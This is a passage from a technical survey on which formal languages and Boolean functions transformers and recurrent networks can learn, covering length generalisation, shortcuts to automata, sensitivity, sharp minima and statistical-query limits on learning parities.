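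Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which neural networks generalise to longer strings. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The networks included transformers, LSTMs, simple recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with a stack or a tape attached. The score was the share of output symbols that the best run predicted correctly, and at least 90% counted as success.

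| Task | Level | Guessing | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | regular | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| PARITY | regular | 50% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Cycle Navigation | regular | 20% | 100% | 100% | 61.9% |
| Modular arithmetic without brackets | regular | 20% | 100% | 100% | 24.2% |
| Reverse a string | context-free | 50% | 62.0% | 60.9% | 62.3% |
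| Duplicate a string | context-sensitive | 50% | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% |
| Sort the symbols | context-sensitive | 20% | 27.9% | 99.3% | 91.9% |

The recurrent networks roughly followed the hierarchy. The simple ones solved only the four regular tasks. A stack let them also solve three of the four context-free tasks, and a tape let them also solve four of the seven context-sensitive ones. The transformer solved one regular task (even pairs) and one context-sensitive task (sorting).

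The Chomsky hierarchy ranks sorting above PARITY because it measures the amount of memory a task needs. It assumes a machine that updates its memory after each symbol, as a recurrent network does but a transformer does not. Sorting symbols from a small alphabet requires only a count of each symbol, which a transformer can compute by averaging. PARITY requires one bit of memory, but a sequential machine may have to flip that bit after every symbol, and a transformer has no such repeated update. C-RASP better predicts what transformers can learn because it is built from the counts and comparisons that attention can perform.

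Delétang and colleagues suspected that position encodings caused many of the failures. On the string-reversal task, a transformer's first-layer activations looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. They tried five ways of handling position, including no encoding, and reported the best results, so no single encoding explains the failures.

Delétang and colleagues' tasks turn one string into another, so Butoi and colleagues made a similar comparison with recognition tasks. No architecture generalised perfectly on any of their 18 languages except regular ones and MAJORITY. The transformer generalised perfectly on only some of the languages where the recurrent networks did. Recurrent networks therefore kept their advantage on regular languages when the task changed, but the neat match between recurrent architectures and levels of the hierarchy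 applies only to tasks that transform strings.

### Random probabilistic automata

Hand-picked languages may favour one architecture by accident. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead used 2,100 randomly generated probabilistic automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. The researchers sampled 20,000 strings from each automaton and trained about 15,000 LSTMs and 15,000 transformers of various widths as language models. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the automaton's and the network's distributions over whole strings, then used linear regression to relate this error to properties of the automaton.

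One of these properties is the rank of the automaton. Each state has a list of scores, one for each possible next symbol and one for stopping, which softmax turns into probabilities. The rank is the number of independent lists. If an automaton has 16 states but every list is a combination of the same two, its rank is 2. A network computes its scores by multiplying its final vector by a fixed matrix, so that vector needs at least as many entries as the rank. Borenstein and colleagues proved this bound for any architecture of this form, but a wide enough network may still be unable to follow the automaton's transitions.

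For an automaton and network with average properties, the regression predicts an error of 8.7 bits for LSTMs and 13.5 for transformers. The table shows how the error changes when one property increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Property | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | +4.1 | +3.0 |
| Expected string length | +3.2 | +11.7 |
| Number of states | +0.7 | +0.6 |
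| Entropy (randomness of the strings) | −0.9 | −7.9 |
| Width of the network | −0.6 | −2.8 |

The number of states again matters little. Length matters partly because the divergence between distributions over whole strings adds up the errors at every position, so doubling the number of symbols doubles the divergence if the error per symbol stays the same. This applies to both architectures, so it does not by itself explain why length matters so much more for transformers.

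Borenstein and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the networks for each language, which probably hurt the transformers more than the LSTMs. They expected the LSTM's lead to persist with better tuning but did not test this. They also did not study how the amount of training data affects the results. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues later cited the study as one that does not control for confounding between the parts of an automaton. A regression can adjust for the properties it includes, but not for others that vary with them. This criticism affects the estimates for particular properties more than the comparison between architectures, because both architectures trained on strings from the same automata.

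### Data needs within the training lengths

Most of these comparisons test longer strings, so they don't show whether transformers would catch up if the training data covered every length of interest. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data this would take. Their main task is adding at most 30 numbers modulo m, which is PARITY when m = 2. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, using more than 200,000 runs in total.

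When the networks received only the final sum as feedback, a six-layer transformer learned the task only for very small moduli and short sequences. A one-layer LSTM learned larger moduli and longer sequences from far fewer examples. With feedback on the running sum at every position, the transformer could learn the task, but it still needed about two million sequences for sums modulo 5 with a maximum length of 20.

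Transformers learned strings of a single fixed length fairly efficiently. They needed much more data for a mixture of lengths, because what they learned at one length helped little at others and sometimes made them worse. LSTMs improved at one length when they trained on another. The architectures that shared more of what they learned between lengths also generalised better to longer strings.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the earlier input each network can access. A recurrent network has only its current state, so it has to add each number as it arrives, and the same update works at any length. A transformer can recompute the answer from the whole sequence at every position, so it doesn't have to learn a reusable step.

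*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrent computation greatly extended the range of lengths that models could handle, while enlarging fixed-depth transformers helped much less. The benefit of recurrence depended on how the input represented operations and positions, and even recurrent models' accuracy approached chance on much longer sequences.

### Shortcuts to automata

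A transformer that learns a regular language has to fit the automaton's many steps into a few layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define a shortcut as any solution that reproduces an automaton's states on T symbols with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. To exclude networks that store every answer, they look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T.

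One kind combines the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, as described earlier, and needs about log T layers for any automaton. A second kind needs a number of layers that does not depend on T. It uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem to split an automaton into counters that work modulo a number and memory units that store the last value written. Each component needs one layer, in which attention adds up a counter's inputs or finds the most recent write to a memory unit.

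A lamp has two buttons. "Toggle" switches it between on and off, and "off" always turns it off. The lamp is initially off, and the network has to determine the lamp's state after a sequence of presses.

1. A counter records whether the total number of toggles so far is odd (1) or even (0).
2. A memory unit, which starts at 0, stores the counter's value at the latest press of "off".
3. The lamp is on if the counter and the memory differ.

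After toggle, toggle, toggle, off, toggle, the counter is 0 because there were four toggles. The memory is 1 because there were three toggles before "off". The values differ, so the lamp is on. The same two layers work for any number of presses, as long as the feed-forward network can distinguish odd totals from even ones.

Components can depend on earlier ones, as the memory unit here reads the counter. The number of layers grows with the number of states but not with the string's length. The construction covers all automata except those that contain a non-solvable group such as S5.

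Some automata have even shallower shortcuts. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a walker moves left or right along a row of n cells and stays in place when it hits a wall. Two layers are enough to compute the walker's position for any n, because the network can find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up the moves since then.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols labelled with the correct state at every position. For every automaton, including the one for S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, although the more complex automata needed more layers. This is consistent with the limit on S5, since combining neighbours in pairs takes only seven rounds for 100 symbols.

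Training was unstable. Runs with identical settings produced very different results, and some networks lost accuracy as training continued. Success also depended on frequent labels. For S5, transformers often failed when the training data labeled the state at only a few positions, while LSTMs continued to do well.

Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed to learn PARITY at length 8, but they received only one label per string. Liu and colleagues' transformers, which did learn it, received 100 labels per string, so they could learn from short prefixes before they could handle the whole string.

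### How shortcuts break when the data shift

In the counter shortcut for PARITY, attention counts the ones, and the feed-forward network has to learn for each count whether it is odd or even. The network may therefore give the wrong answer for counts that rarely occur in training.

In random strings of 100 bits, the number of ones is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. About one string in 1.8 billion has 80 or more ones, and Liu and colleagues trained on at most a million strings. When they changed the probability of a one at test time but kept the length and the rule the same, the transformers' accuracy fell. Accuracy was also lower for strings with unusual numbers of ones. An LSTM's accuracy remained perfect, since its update does not depend on how many ones it has read.

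This also explains some of the failures on longer strings, because they contain larger counts. Unfamiliar position encodings contribute as well. Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training so that training included every position number used in the test. This improved accuracy on longer strings of PARITY and nested brackets but did not make it perfect, and removing the encodings had a similar effect.

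An easy way to detect this kind of shortcut for PARITY is to keep the length fixed and vary the proportion of ones. If accuracy falls as the number of ones moves away from its usual range, the network probably relies on a learned table of counts.

### Rare errors on the flip-flop language

The flip-flop experiments found errors that are much rarer and harder to explain. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, with at least 25 runs for each choice they tested. Their standard network had six layers and 19 million weights, far more than remembering one bit should require.

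Long gaps between writes were very rare in the training strings. When 80% of instructions are "ignore" and 10% are writes, the probability of 100 instructions in a row without a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The test strings with 98% "ignore" instructions contain many such gaps. But long gaps cannot fully explain the errors, because the transformers also made mistakes on the strings with only 10% "ignore" instructions, where the last write is usually very close. The number of errors varied between runs and even between points in the same run.

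Training on a mixture of strings with 10%, 90% and 98% "ignore" instructions helped most. Six of 25 runs then made no errors on the tests, which required more than 300,000 predictions. Larger networks, longer training and more strings from the original source helped much less, and sometimes reduced errors on one kind of test string while increasing them on the other.

Liu and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards concentrated attention, in case the errors came from attention spreading too thinly over long strings. This could reduce errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them. Thinly spread attention is only one of several causes, because in some of the remaining errors an attention head put nearly all its weight on the wrong write instruction, often one near the start of the string.

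A normal test can easily miss errors this rare. If a network makes one mistake in 10,000 reads, a test with 1,000 reads has a 90% chance of finding none. To support the claim that a transformer has learned a language exactly, researchers need a large test set with many strings of the kinds that were rare in training.

### What attention patterns show about the algorithm

Researchers often try to identify a network's algorithm by looking at where its attention heads attend. Bracket languages seem well suited to this because the usual algorithm is simple. To choose the right closing bracket, a network could attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which is the top item on a stack.

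In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two kinds of bracket nested at most four deep. All the networks predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most had not learned to attend to the top of the stack.

Their attention patterns also differed between random starting points. Wen and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the attention patterns of 40 networks on one string. It was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only the kind and depth of each bracket, the difference fell to 0.24. Even then, changing the learning rate or the way depth was encoded could change the pattern.

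Many patterns work because the network only has to satisfy a balance condition. Inserting a matched pair such as "()" into a string many times should not affect which bracket comes next. But if the contributions of "(" and ")" to the second layer's attention output do not cancel, many copies will eventually outweigh everything else, and the network can no longer identify which bracket is still open. Wen and colleagues proved that, with a first layer of this restricted kind and under mild conditions, the network can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of matched brackets cancel.

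Even uniform attention can satisfy this condition. In the string [(), the contributions of the round brackets cancel and leave only the opening square bracket, so the network can predict "]". Layer normalisation keeps this signal from fading as the string gets longer. When Wen and colleagues forced attention to be uniform, the trained networks were more than 99% accurate. Uniform attention looks the same whatever the task, so the attention pattern in these networks contains no information about the algorithm.

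Looking at a single weight matrix can mislead in the same way. Wen and colleagues proved that pruning a large random transformer in two different ways can closely approximate two quite different smaller transformers, while leaving any one chosen matrix identical in both pruned versions. That matrix may belong to layers that only pass their input along.

These results concern methods that examine one component at a time. Bhattamishra and colleagues had better evidence that their networks counted brackets, because the attention weights, the values and the attention output all matched the same construction. Correlations like these still do not prove that the network uses the ratio. Proving that would require changing the ratio inside the network and checking whether the predictions change as expected.

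The balance condition depends on several components together, and it was more informative than the attention patterns. Networks that violated it more were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols. Wen and colleagues then added a loss term that penalised any change in predictions caused by putting matched brackets in front of a string. Networks trained with this term came closer to balance and generalised better to the longer strings.

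## When training fails: sensitivity and the loss landscape

Transformers learn MAJORITY easily but often fail to learn PARITY, a difference that expressivity results do not explain. Hahn and Rofin attribute it to how often flipping a single bit changes the answer. They prove that if a transformer computes PARITY on very long strings, almost any tiny change to its weights makes it fail.

### Average sensitivity

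The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of a given length. For strings of 15 bits, it is:

- 15 for PARITY, because every flip changes the answer
- 1 for FIRST, because only the first bit matters
- about 3.14 for MAJORITY, because a flip matters only if the string has seven or eight ones. There are 6,435 strings with seven ones and 6,435 with eight, and in each of them eight flips change the answer, so the average is 2 × 6,435 × 8 / 32,768.

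For strings of n bits, the average sensitivity is n for PARITY and 1 for FIRST, and it grows in proportion to √n for MAJORITY.

Average sensitivity is closely related to the degree of a polynomial. If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, every function of n bits is a sum of products of bits, each with its own coefficient. PARITY is the single product x₁x₂…xₙ, which is +1 when the number of ones is even. MAJORITY on three bits, with the more common symbol as its output, is

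½ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. To get the average sensitivity, we square each coefficient, multiply it by the degree of its product, and add up the results:

as(f) = Σ coefficient² × degree

For MAJORITY on three bits, this gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. MAJORITY's polynomial has the highest possible degree, but most of the weight is on single bits, so its average sensitivity is half that of PARITY.

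PARITY is sensitive even though it can be built from two nested majority votes. A string has an odd number of ones exactly when most of its ones pass this test: counting from the start up to and including that one, more than half of all the ones have occurred. In 10110, the second and third ones pass but the first does not, so a majority passes. With four ones, only two pass, which is not a majority. Each vote has an average sensitivity of about √n, and nesting them multiplies this to n. Hahn and Rofin point out that theories such as TC0 cannot separate PARITY from MAJORITY because they allow simple steps to be combined freely, but average sensitivity can.

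### Why sensitive functions need large weights or strong magnification

Hahn's earlier bound limited the effect of each bit separately, which wrongly suggested that FIRST should be hard to learn. The newer proof limits the combined effect of all the bits on a typical string.

The argument starts with the first attention layer. Suppose a head attends to ones. In a string of zeros, flipping any bit would redirect all of the head's attention to that bit. But nearly all random strings contain many ones, which share the attention, so a single flip has little effect. Hahn and Rofin prove that on all but a tiny fraction of strings, the changes in a head's attention weights, added up over all n possible flips, total at most a constant times log n. This bound holds however large the first layer's query and key matrices are. It is compatible with FIRST, where one bit has all the influence, but PARITY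 needs each of the n bits to have a large effect.

Later layers can amplify these small effects through large weights or through layer normalisation, which magnifies differences when the entries of a vector are almost equal. For each layer, Hahn and Rofin take the largest magnification at any position and add 1. The product of these numbers over all layers is the blow-up for the string x. They prove that

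C × E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ as(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

where E is the average over all strings of length n, H is the number of heads per layer, and C depends on the sizes of the weights and embeddings. The last term is negligible for long strings. The table gives the value of as(f) / √(n log n).

| Function | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 4.7 | 33 | 269 |
| MAJORITY | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
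| FIRST | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

C is not known in advance, so only the trend matters. For PARITY, either the weights or the blow-up must grow without limit as strings get longer. MAJORITY needs a growing blow-up only on or near strings with almost equal numbers of zeros and ones, which become rarer as n grows.

### Why small changes to the weights destroy a PARITY solution

To compute PARITY on longer and longer inputs, a transformer with fixed weights needs an ever larger blow-up, so some vector must have almost equal entries just before layer normalisation. Adding a small random amount to every weight shifts each of the vector's d entries by a different amount, so they are very unlikely to remain almost equal.

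Hahn and Rofin show that after such a change, the magnification in each layer is very probably at most about 1 + n^(3/d) on long strings. With d = 128, n^(3/d) is only 1.4 for a string of a million bits. The transformer's average sensitivity then grows roughly no faster than n^(1/2 + 6L/d), where L is the number of layers. This is slower growth than n if d is greater than 12L, as it is in most real transformers.

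A function f with such low average sensitivity cannot resemble PARITY. Let λ be its coefficient for the product of all n bits. By the formula for average sensitivity, λ²n is at most as(f), so λ approaches zero as n grows. Since λ is also the average of the function's output times the correct PARITY answer, the output's correlation with PARITY approaches zero too.

The theorem expresses this through the sharpness of the solution, which is the average squared change in the output T when a random change Δ of total size ρ is added to the weights θ:

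S(ρ, n) = E (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²

For a transformer with d > 12L and outputs between −1 and 1,

lim_{ρ→0} lim inf_{n→∞} S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf_{n→∞} as(T) / 2n − L × e^(−Ω(d))

The last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. If the outputs are exactly +1 and −1, the factor 2 disappears.

For PARITY, as(T)/n is 1, so the sharpness is close to 1 or higher, which is as bad as answering 0 to every input. For MAJORITY, as(T)/n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the theorem gives no lower bound above zero.

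The theorem fixes the size of the change first and then lets the strings get longer. Any change, however small, ruins PARITY on sufficiently long strings, but the theorem does not give the length at which this happens. The result helps explain why length generalisation is so hard for PARITY. Even if some weights are correct at every length, training would have to find them exactly, because a slight error causes failure on long strings. Writing out intermediate steps avoids the problem because each step depends on only a few bits.

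The theorem also extends to weights that vary with n, provided C stays bounded. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) constructed a four-layer transformer for PARITY with softmax attention and no layer normalisation. Its position encodings grow with the position, so C grows too and the theorem does not apply, which leaves open whether this solution is equally fragile. The paper also proves that average sensitivity in a one-layer transformer of this kind cannot grow much faster than √n, so one layer can compute MAJORITY but not PARITY.

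### Sharpness in trained transformers

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, which outputs the average of the bits. They trained each network on random strings of a single length between 4 and 30, with ten random starting points per function and length. They measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

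For PARITY, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and approached 1 at around 30 bits. For MAJORITY it rose by only 0.0018 per bit, and for FIRST and MEAN it hardly changed.

Hahn and Rofin also observed the trade-off between weights and blow-up. When they varied the learning rate and the weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, networks with smaller weights had a larger blow-up. For PARITY, longer strings required larger weights or a larger blow-up, but no such increase was visible for the other functions.

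In an average over 39 successful training runs on PARITY at length 25, the sharpness jumped as the loss fell to zero, and the blow-up rose slightly. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the blow-up kept growing. Without weight decay, the sharpness eventually fell further, but even after 100,000 steps it was far higher than for the less sensitive functions.

Hahn and Rofin discarded every run whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001, so their experiments show what successful PARITY solutions look like, but not how often training finds one. The jump at length 25 also does not prove that sharpness delayed learning, since any accurate solution might have been sharp whatever caused the delay.

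### The bias towards low sensitivity

If training favours flat minima, it should also favour low-sensitivity functions when several functions fit the data. Hahn and Rofin tested this with random functions on 10-bit strings. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, then recorded its answers on all of them. The function it learned had lower average sensitivity than the original, especially when the training set was small. Filling in the missing answers at random would have given an average sensitivity of about 5, the same as the original's, so the reduction reflects a bias towards low sensitivity.

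Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on the complete tables of the original and the extrapolated functions. The solutions for the extrapolated functions were flatter, as the theory predicts. The link from flatness to training is still an assumption, which they base on other research suggesting that gradient descent tends towards flatter minima. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a study by Vasudeva and colleagues that also found flatter minima and greater robustness in models with lower sensitivity.

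Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues had already found this preference in experiments, reported in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022). They gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained transformers and LSTMs until the models fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures but ended lower in the transformers.

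The bias can help transformers learn sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the bits. One example is the parity of four fixed positions in a string of 40 bits, which has an average sensitivity of 4. Transformers learned this function from 30,000 training strings, while LSTMs memorised the training set and scored about 50% on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs generalised easily and the transformers struggled.

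The transformers also learned the four-bit parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they had learned the rule without memorising the errors. In some cases they began to fit the errors after much longer training.

With only 1,000 examples, the transformers overfitted in every run, and they did not generalise well on functions of five bits in strings of 100. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that a bias toward low-sensitivity functions does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parities. When string length varied, transformers and LSTMs performed similarly.

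### The bias towards low degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied what networks learn when some combinations of bits never occur in training. They proposed that training tends to find the polynomial that fits the data with as little weight as possible on the highest-degree products of bits, then on the next highest, and so on.

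For example, suppose three voters each vote +1 or −1, the target is the majority vote, and the first two voters never both vote −1 in the training data. The polynomial for MAJORITY has degree 3, but this one has degree 2 and gives the same answers on all the training data:

½ (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

If the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes +1, the majority is −1 but this polynomial gives +1. So a preference for low degree leads to a wrong answer on the missing data.

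Abbe and colleagues proved that training finds the lowest-degree solution in three types of simpler model, including two-layer linear networks, but they had only experimental evidence for transformers. Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers real transformer architectures and shows that a solution is sharp if it puts much of its weight on degrees close to n.

A preference for low degree can still differ from a preference for low sensitivity. In the voting example, the degree-2 polynomial has an average sensitivity of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for MAJORITY, partly because it outputs −3 when all three voters vote −1. If we keep only the sign of its output, its average sensitivity falls to 1.25.

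### Flat solutions for low-degree functions

Sensitive functions have sharp minima, but it does not follow that simpler functions have flat ones, or that a flat minimum will generalise. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) address both questions in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* for functions made up of ω parities, each over D bits.

In one construction, a transformer's attention averages the D relevant bits, and a feed-forward network determines whether their sum is even or odd. A second attention layer adds up the parities. As D grows, the feed-forward network has to switch between its two answers more often, which makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights. The sharpness of this solution, measured as the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all the weights, is at most proportional to ωD³. Doubling the degree D can therefore raise this limit eightfold. The construction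 has no layer normalisation, so high degree can produce sharp solutions in more than one way.

The second part of the proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error on new data in terms of the size of the weights and the training error after noise is added to the weights. If training finds a perfect fit that is flatter and has smaller weights than the constructed solution, the bound for the construction also applies to the trained network. Lintilhac and Shaikh assume an idealised learner that finds such a fit, but do not prove that SGD does.

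In experiments with 8,192 training examples, the trained networks had smaller weights and about 100 times lower sharpness than the construction, which makes the assumption plausible for these tasks. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with degree. However, degree 5 was the highest at which training converged, and training there took many times longer than at lower degrees.

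The fully proved bound is very loose. For ten parities of two bits each in 20-bit strings, it becomes useful only with about two billion examples, far more than the roughly one million such strings that exist. A version that replaces one term with measurements becomes useful at 8,192 examples, but it is no longer a purely mathematical guarantee.

### How much of the failure sensitivity explains

The theory is more convincing about why PARITY solutions are fragile on long strings than about why training fails on short ones. Altabaa and colleagues could not train a four-layer transformer to fit PARITY at length 8, but Hahn and Rofin obtained accurate networks at lengths up to 30, and Bhattamishra and colleagues at lengths up to 20. The failure at length 8 therefore probably depends on the particular network or training settings as well as the function's sensitivity.

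Results about very long strings can also make a task look harder than it is in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on sufficiently long inputs, almost every setting of a transformer's weights gives a function with at least one string where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. FIRST has no such string, so the result predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn it, but they do learn it at practical lengths.

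Hahn and Rofin's proof covers encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They leave open whether the same limits apply to transformers with a causal mask, the usual design for language models.

The theorem describes the loss landscape around a solution but not the path that training takes. A sharp minimum occupies a small region of the space of possible weights, so it might be hard to find, but gradient descent could still lead there. Conversely, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows, for models called tensor networks, that a learning problem can be hard even when the landscape is favourable. Explaining a failed run also requires analysing the gradients.

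Low sensitivity does not guarantee success either. LAST depends on a single bit, like FIRST, but Li and Cotterell's transformers without position encodings did not generalise on it. Altabaa and colleagues compared sensitivity with six theories of expressivity and found that none accounted for all their results. They found predictions that a task would be hard more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. They also warn that a correct prediction of failure does not show that the theory has identified the cause.

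### When low sensitivity helps and when it harms

A bias towards low-sensitivity functions helps when the true rule is less sensitive than the errors in the data. For example, to memorise random wrong labels, a network has to give different answers to similar strings, so a network with this bias is more likely to ignore those labels.

Errors in the input bits can have the opposite effect. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed labels from correct strings, then randomly flipped some bits before showing the strings to the network. They tested whether the network could still learn the rule for correct strings.

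The outcome depends on whether the correct rule also gives the best predictions from the altered strings. Suppose the target is the parity of four bits, and each bit has a 20% chance of being flipped. The parity of the altered bits matches the target 56% of the time, so the original rule still gives the best predictions.

Now suppose the target is "all four bits are ones". Even if all four altered bits are ones, the probability that the original bits were all ones is only 0.8⁴, or 41%. Always answering "no" therefore gives the best predictions from the altered strings, although it is the wrong rule for the original strings.

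In the experiments, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs on majorities of three or five bits at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did. But on 3,200 random functions of a few bits, transformers generally failed to learn the original rule, even though their predictions from noisy strings were nearly optimal. They had learned smoother rules that fit the noisy data.

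To separate the effect of the bias from that of the data, Peters and colleagues chose a target that was almost as accurate on noisy strings as a much less sensitive alternative. The transformers learned the alternative. They learned the target when the loss also rewarded high sensitivity, but only if the strength of that reward was within a narrow range. LSTMs failed too, because they memorised the training data.

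Missing data can cause similar harm. Suppose a network trains on the PARITY of 40 bits, but the last 20 are always zero. The parity of the first 20 bits fits all the training data and has half the degree. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree solution always ignores bits that never vary in training. Once the last 20 bits vary, this solution is wrong on half of all strings.

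## When training fails: limits of gradient-based learning

Sharpness describes the loss near a PARITY solution, but training starts far from any solution and needs gradients that point roughly toward one. For some targets, the gradient at a typical starting point barely depends on the correct rule, so following it does not help. Most proofs of this cover simpler networks than transformers, and many concern a different problem from the PARITY language.

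### Parities over hidden bits

Suppose a string has 30 bits and its label is the parity of 15 of them, but the learner does not know which of the 155,117,520 possible sets of 15 determines the label.

A method that uses individual examples can find the right set quickly. Take a smaller case with three bits, where 110 and 011 have odd parity over the hidden set and 111 has even parity. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for bits in the hidden set and 0 for the others. Modulo 2, the examples give three equations:

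s₁ + s₂ = 1,  s₂ + s₃ = 1,  s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. The hidden set therefore contains the first and third bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the number of examples this method, Gaussian elimination, needs grows only linearly with string length.

In statistical query learning, the learner cannot use such methods because it never sees individual examples. It chooses a function φ(x, y) of a string and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ over the distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. Gradient descent on the full distribution works this way because the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is an average over the data.

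Parities are hard to learn from averages because they are uncorrelated with each other. If we write bits and labels as +1 or −1, a parity is a product of bits. In the product of two different parities, the bits they share cancel, and the product of the remaining bits averages to zero over all strings. Two different parities therefore agree on exactly half of all strings, even if they share 14 of their 15 bits.

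To see what this does to the gradient, let the loss be half the squared difference between the network's output f(x) and the label y. The derivative with respect to one weight w is

E[f(x) g(x)] − E[y g(x)], where g = ∂f/∂w

Only the second term depends on the target, and it measures the correlation between the label and a fixed function g. If we scale g so that its average square is 1, the squares of its correlations with the parities add up to at most 1, because the parities are uncorrelated. In the same way, the squared coordinates of a vector add up to its squared length. There are 155,117,520 candidate parities, so the average squared correlation is at most 1 in 155,117,520, and a typical correlation is at most about 1 in 12,500.

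A batch of 1,000 random examples estimates such an average with an error of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, roughly 400 times the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about 155 million examples per step.

The same sum limits how much the learner can gain from one query. If the tolerance is 0.01, g can have a correlation above 0.01 with fewer than 10,000 candidates. For all the others, the learner may receive the answer that random labels would give. Each query therefore rules out fewer than 10,000 candidates, and finding the right one can take about 15,500 queries. That is still feasible, since a network makes one query per weight at every step. But with 50 relevant bits out of 100, the number of queries rises to about 10²⁵.

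Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries and proved that no efficient algorithm can learn all parities from them. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a version for neural networks in which random noise replaces the worst-case errors. If the target is a random function from some class, the accuracy of the trained network is at most

½ + (J/σ) × (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

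Here m is the number of examples per step, σ is the amount of noise in each gradient, and J is the total size of the gradient steps that training would take on random labels. CP, the cross-predictability, is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class. For a parity of k bits out of n, it is about 1 divided by the number of possible sets of k bits. In the 30-bit example with full gradients, the last factor is about 0.009, so training can beat guessing by much only if J is large compared with σ. With one example per step, the last factor is at least 1 and the bound gives no useful limit.

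### Parities of a few bits

The number of candidates depends strongly on how many of the bits are relevant.

| Relevant bits out of 30 | Candidate sets | Typical correlation with a fixed function, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 1/21 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 1/64 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 1/377 |
| 15 | 155,117,520 | 1/12,455 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |

If k stays fixed as the string length n grows, the number of candidate parities grows only polynomially. Abbe and Sandon conclude that noisy gradient descent can efficiently learn a random parity of k bits exactly when the parity is sparse, meaning that k does not grow with n.

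Ordinary networks do learn sparse parities. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites several proofs and experiments with two-layer networks, including work by Barak and colleagues (2022). The number of examples needed still rises steeply with k, the number of relevant bits. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry needs a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the string length, and batches of about n^(k−1) examples. For strings of 100 bits, going from three relevant bits to four raises the batch size from about 10,000 to about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

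The four-bit parity that Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned has only 91,390 candidate sets.

### Hidden MAJORITY is easy

Now suppose the label is the majority vote of 15 hidden bits out of 30. There are just as many candidate sets, but a single relevant bit gives some information about the label. It decides the vote if the other 14 are tied, which happens with probability 3,432/16,384, or about 0.21. This is also the bit's correlation with the label. The correlation is zero for each of the 15 irrelevant bits.

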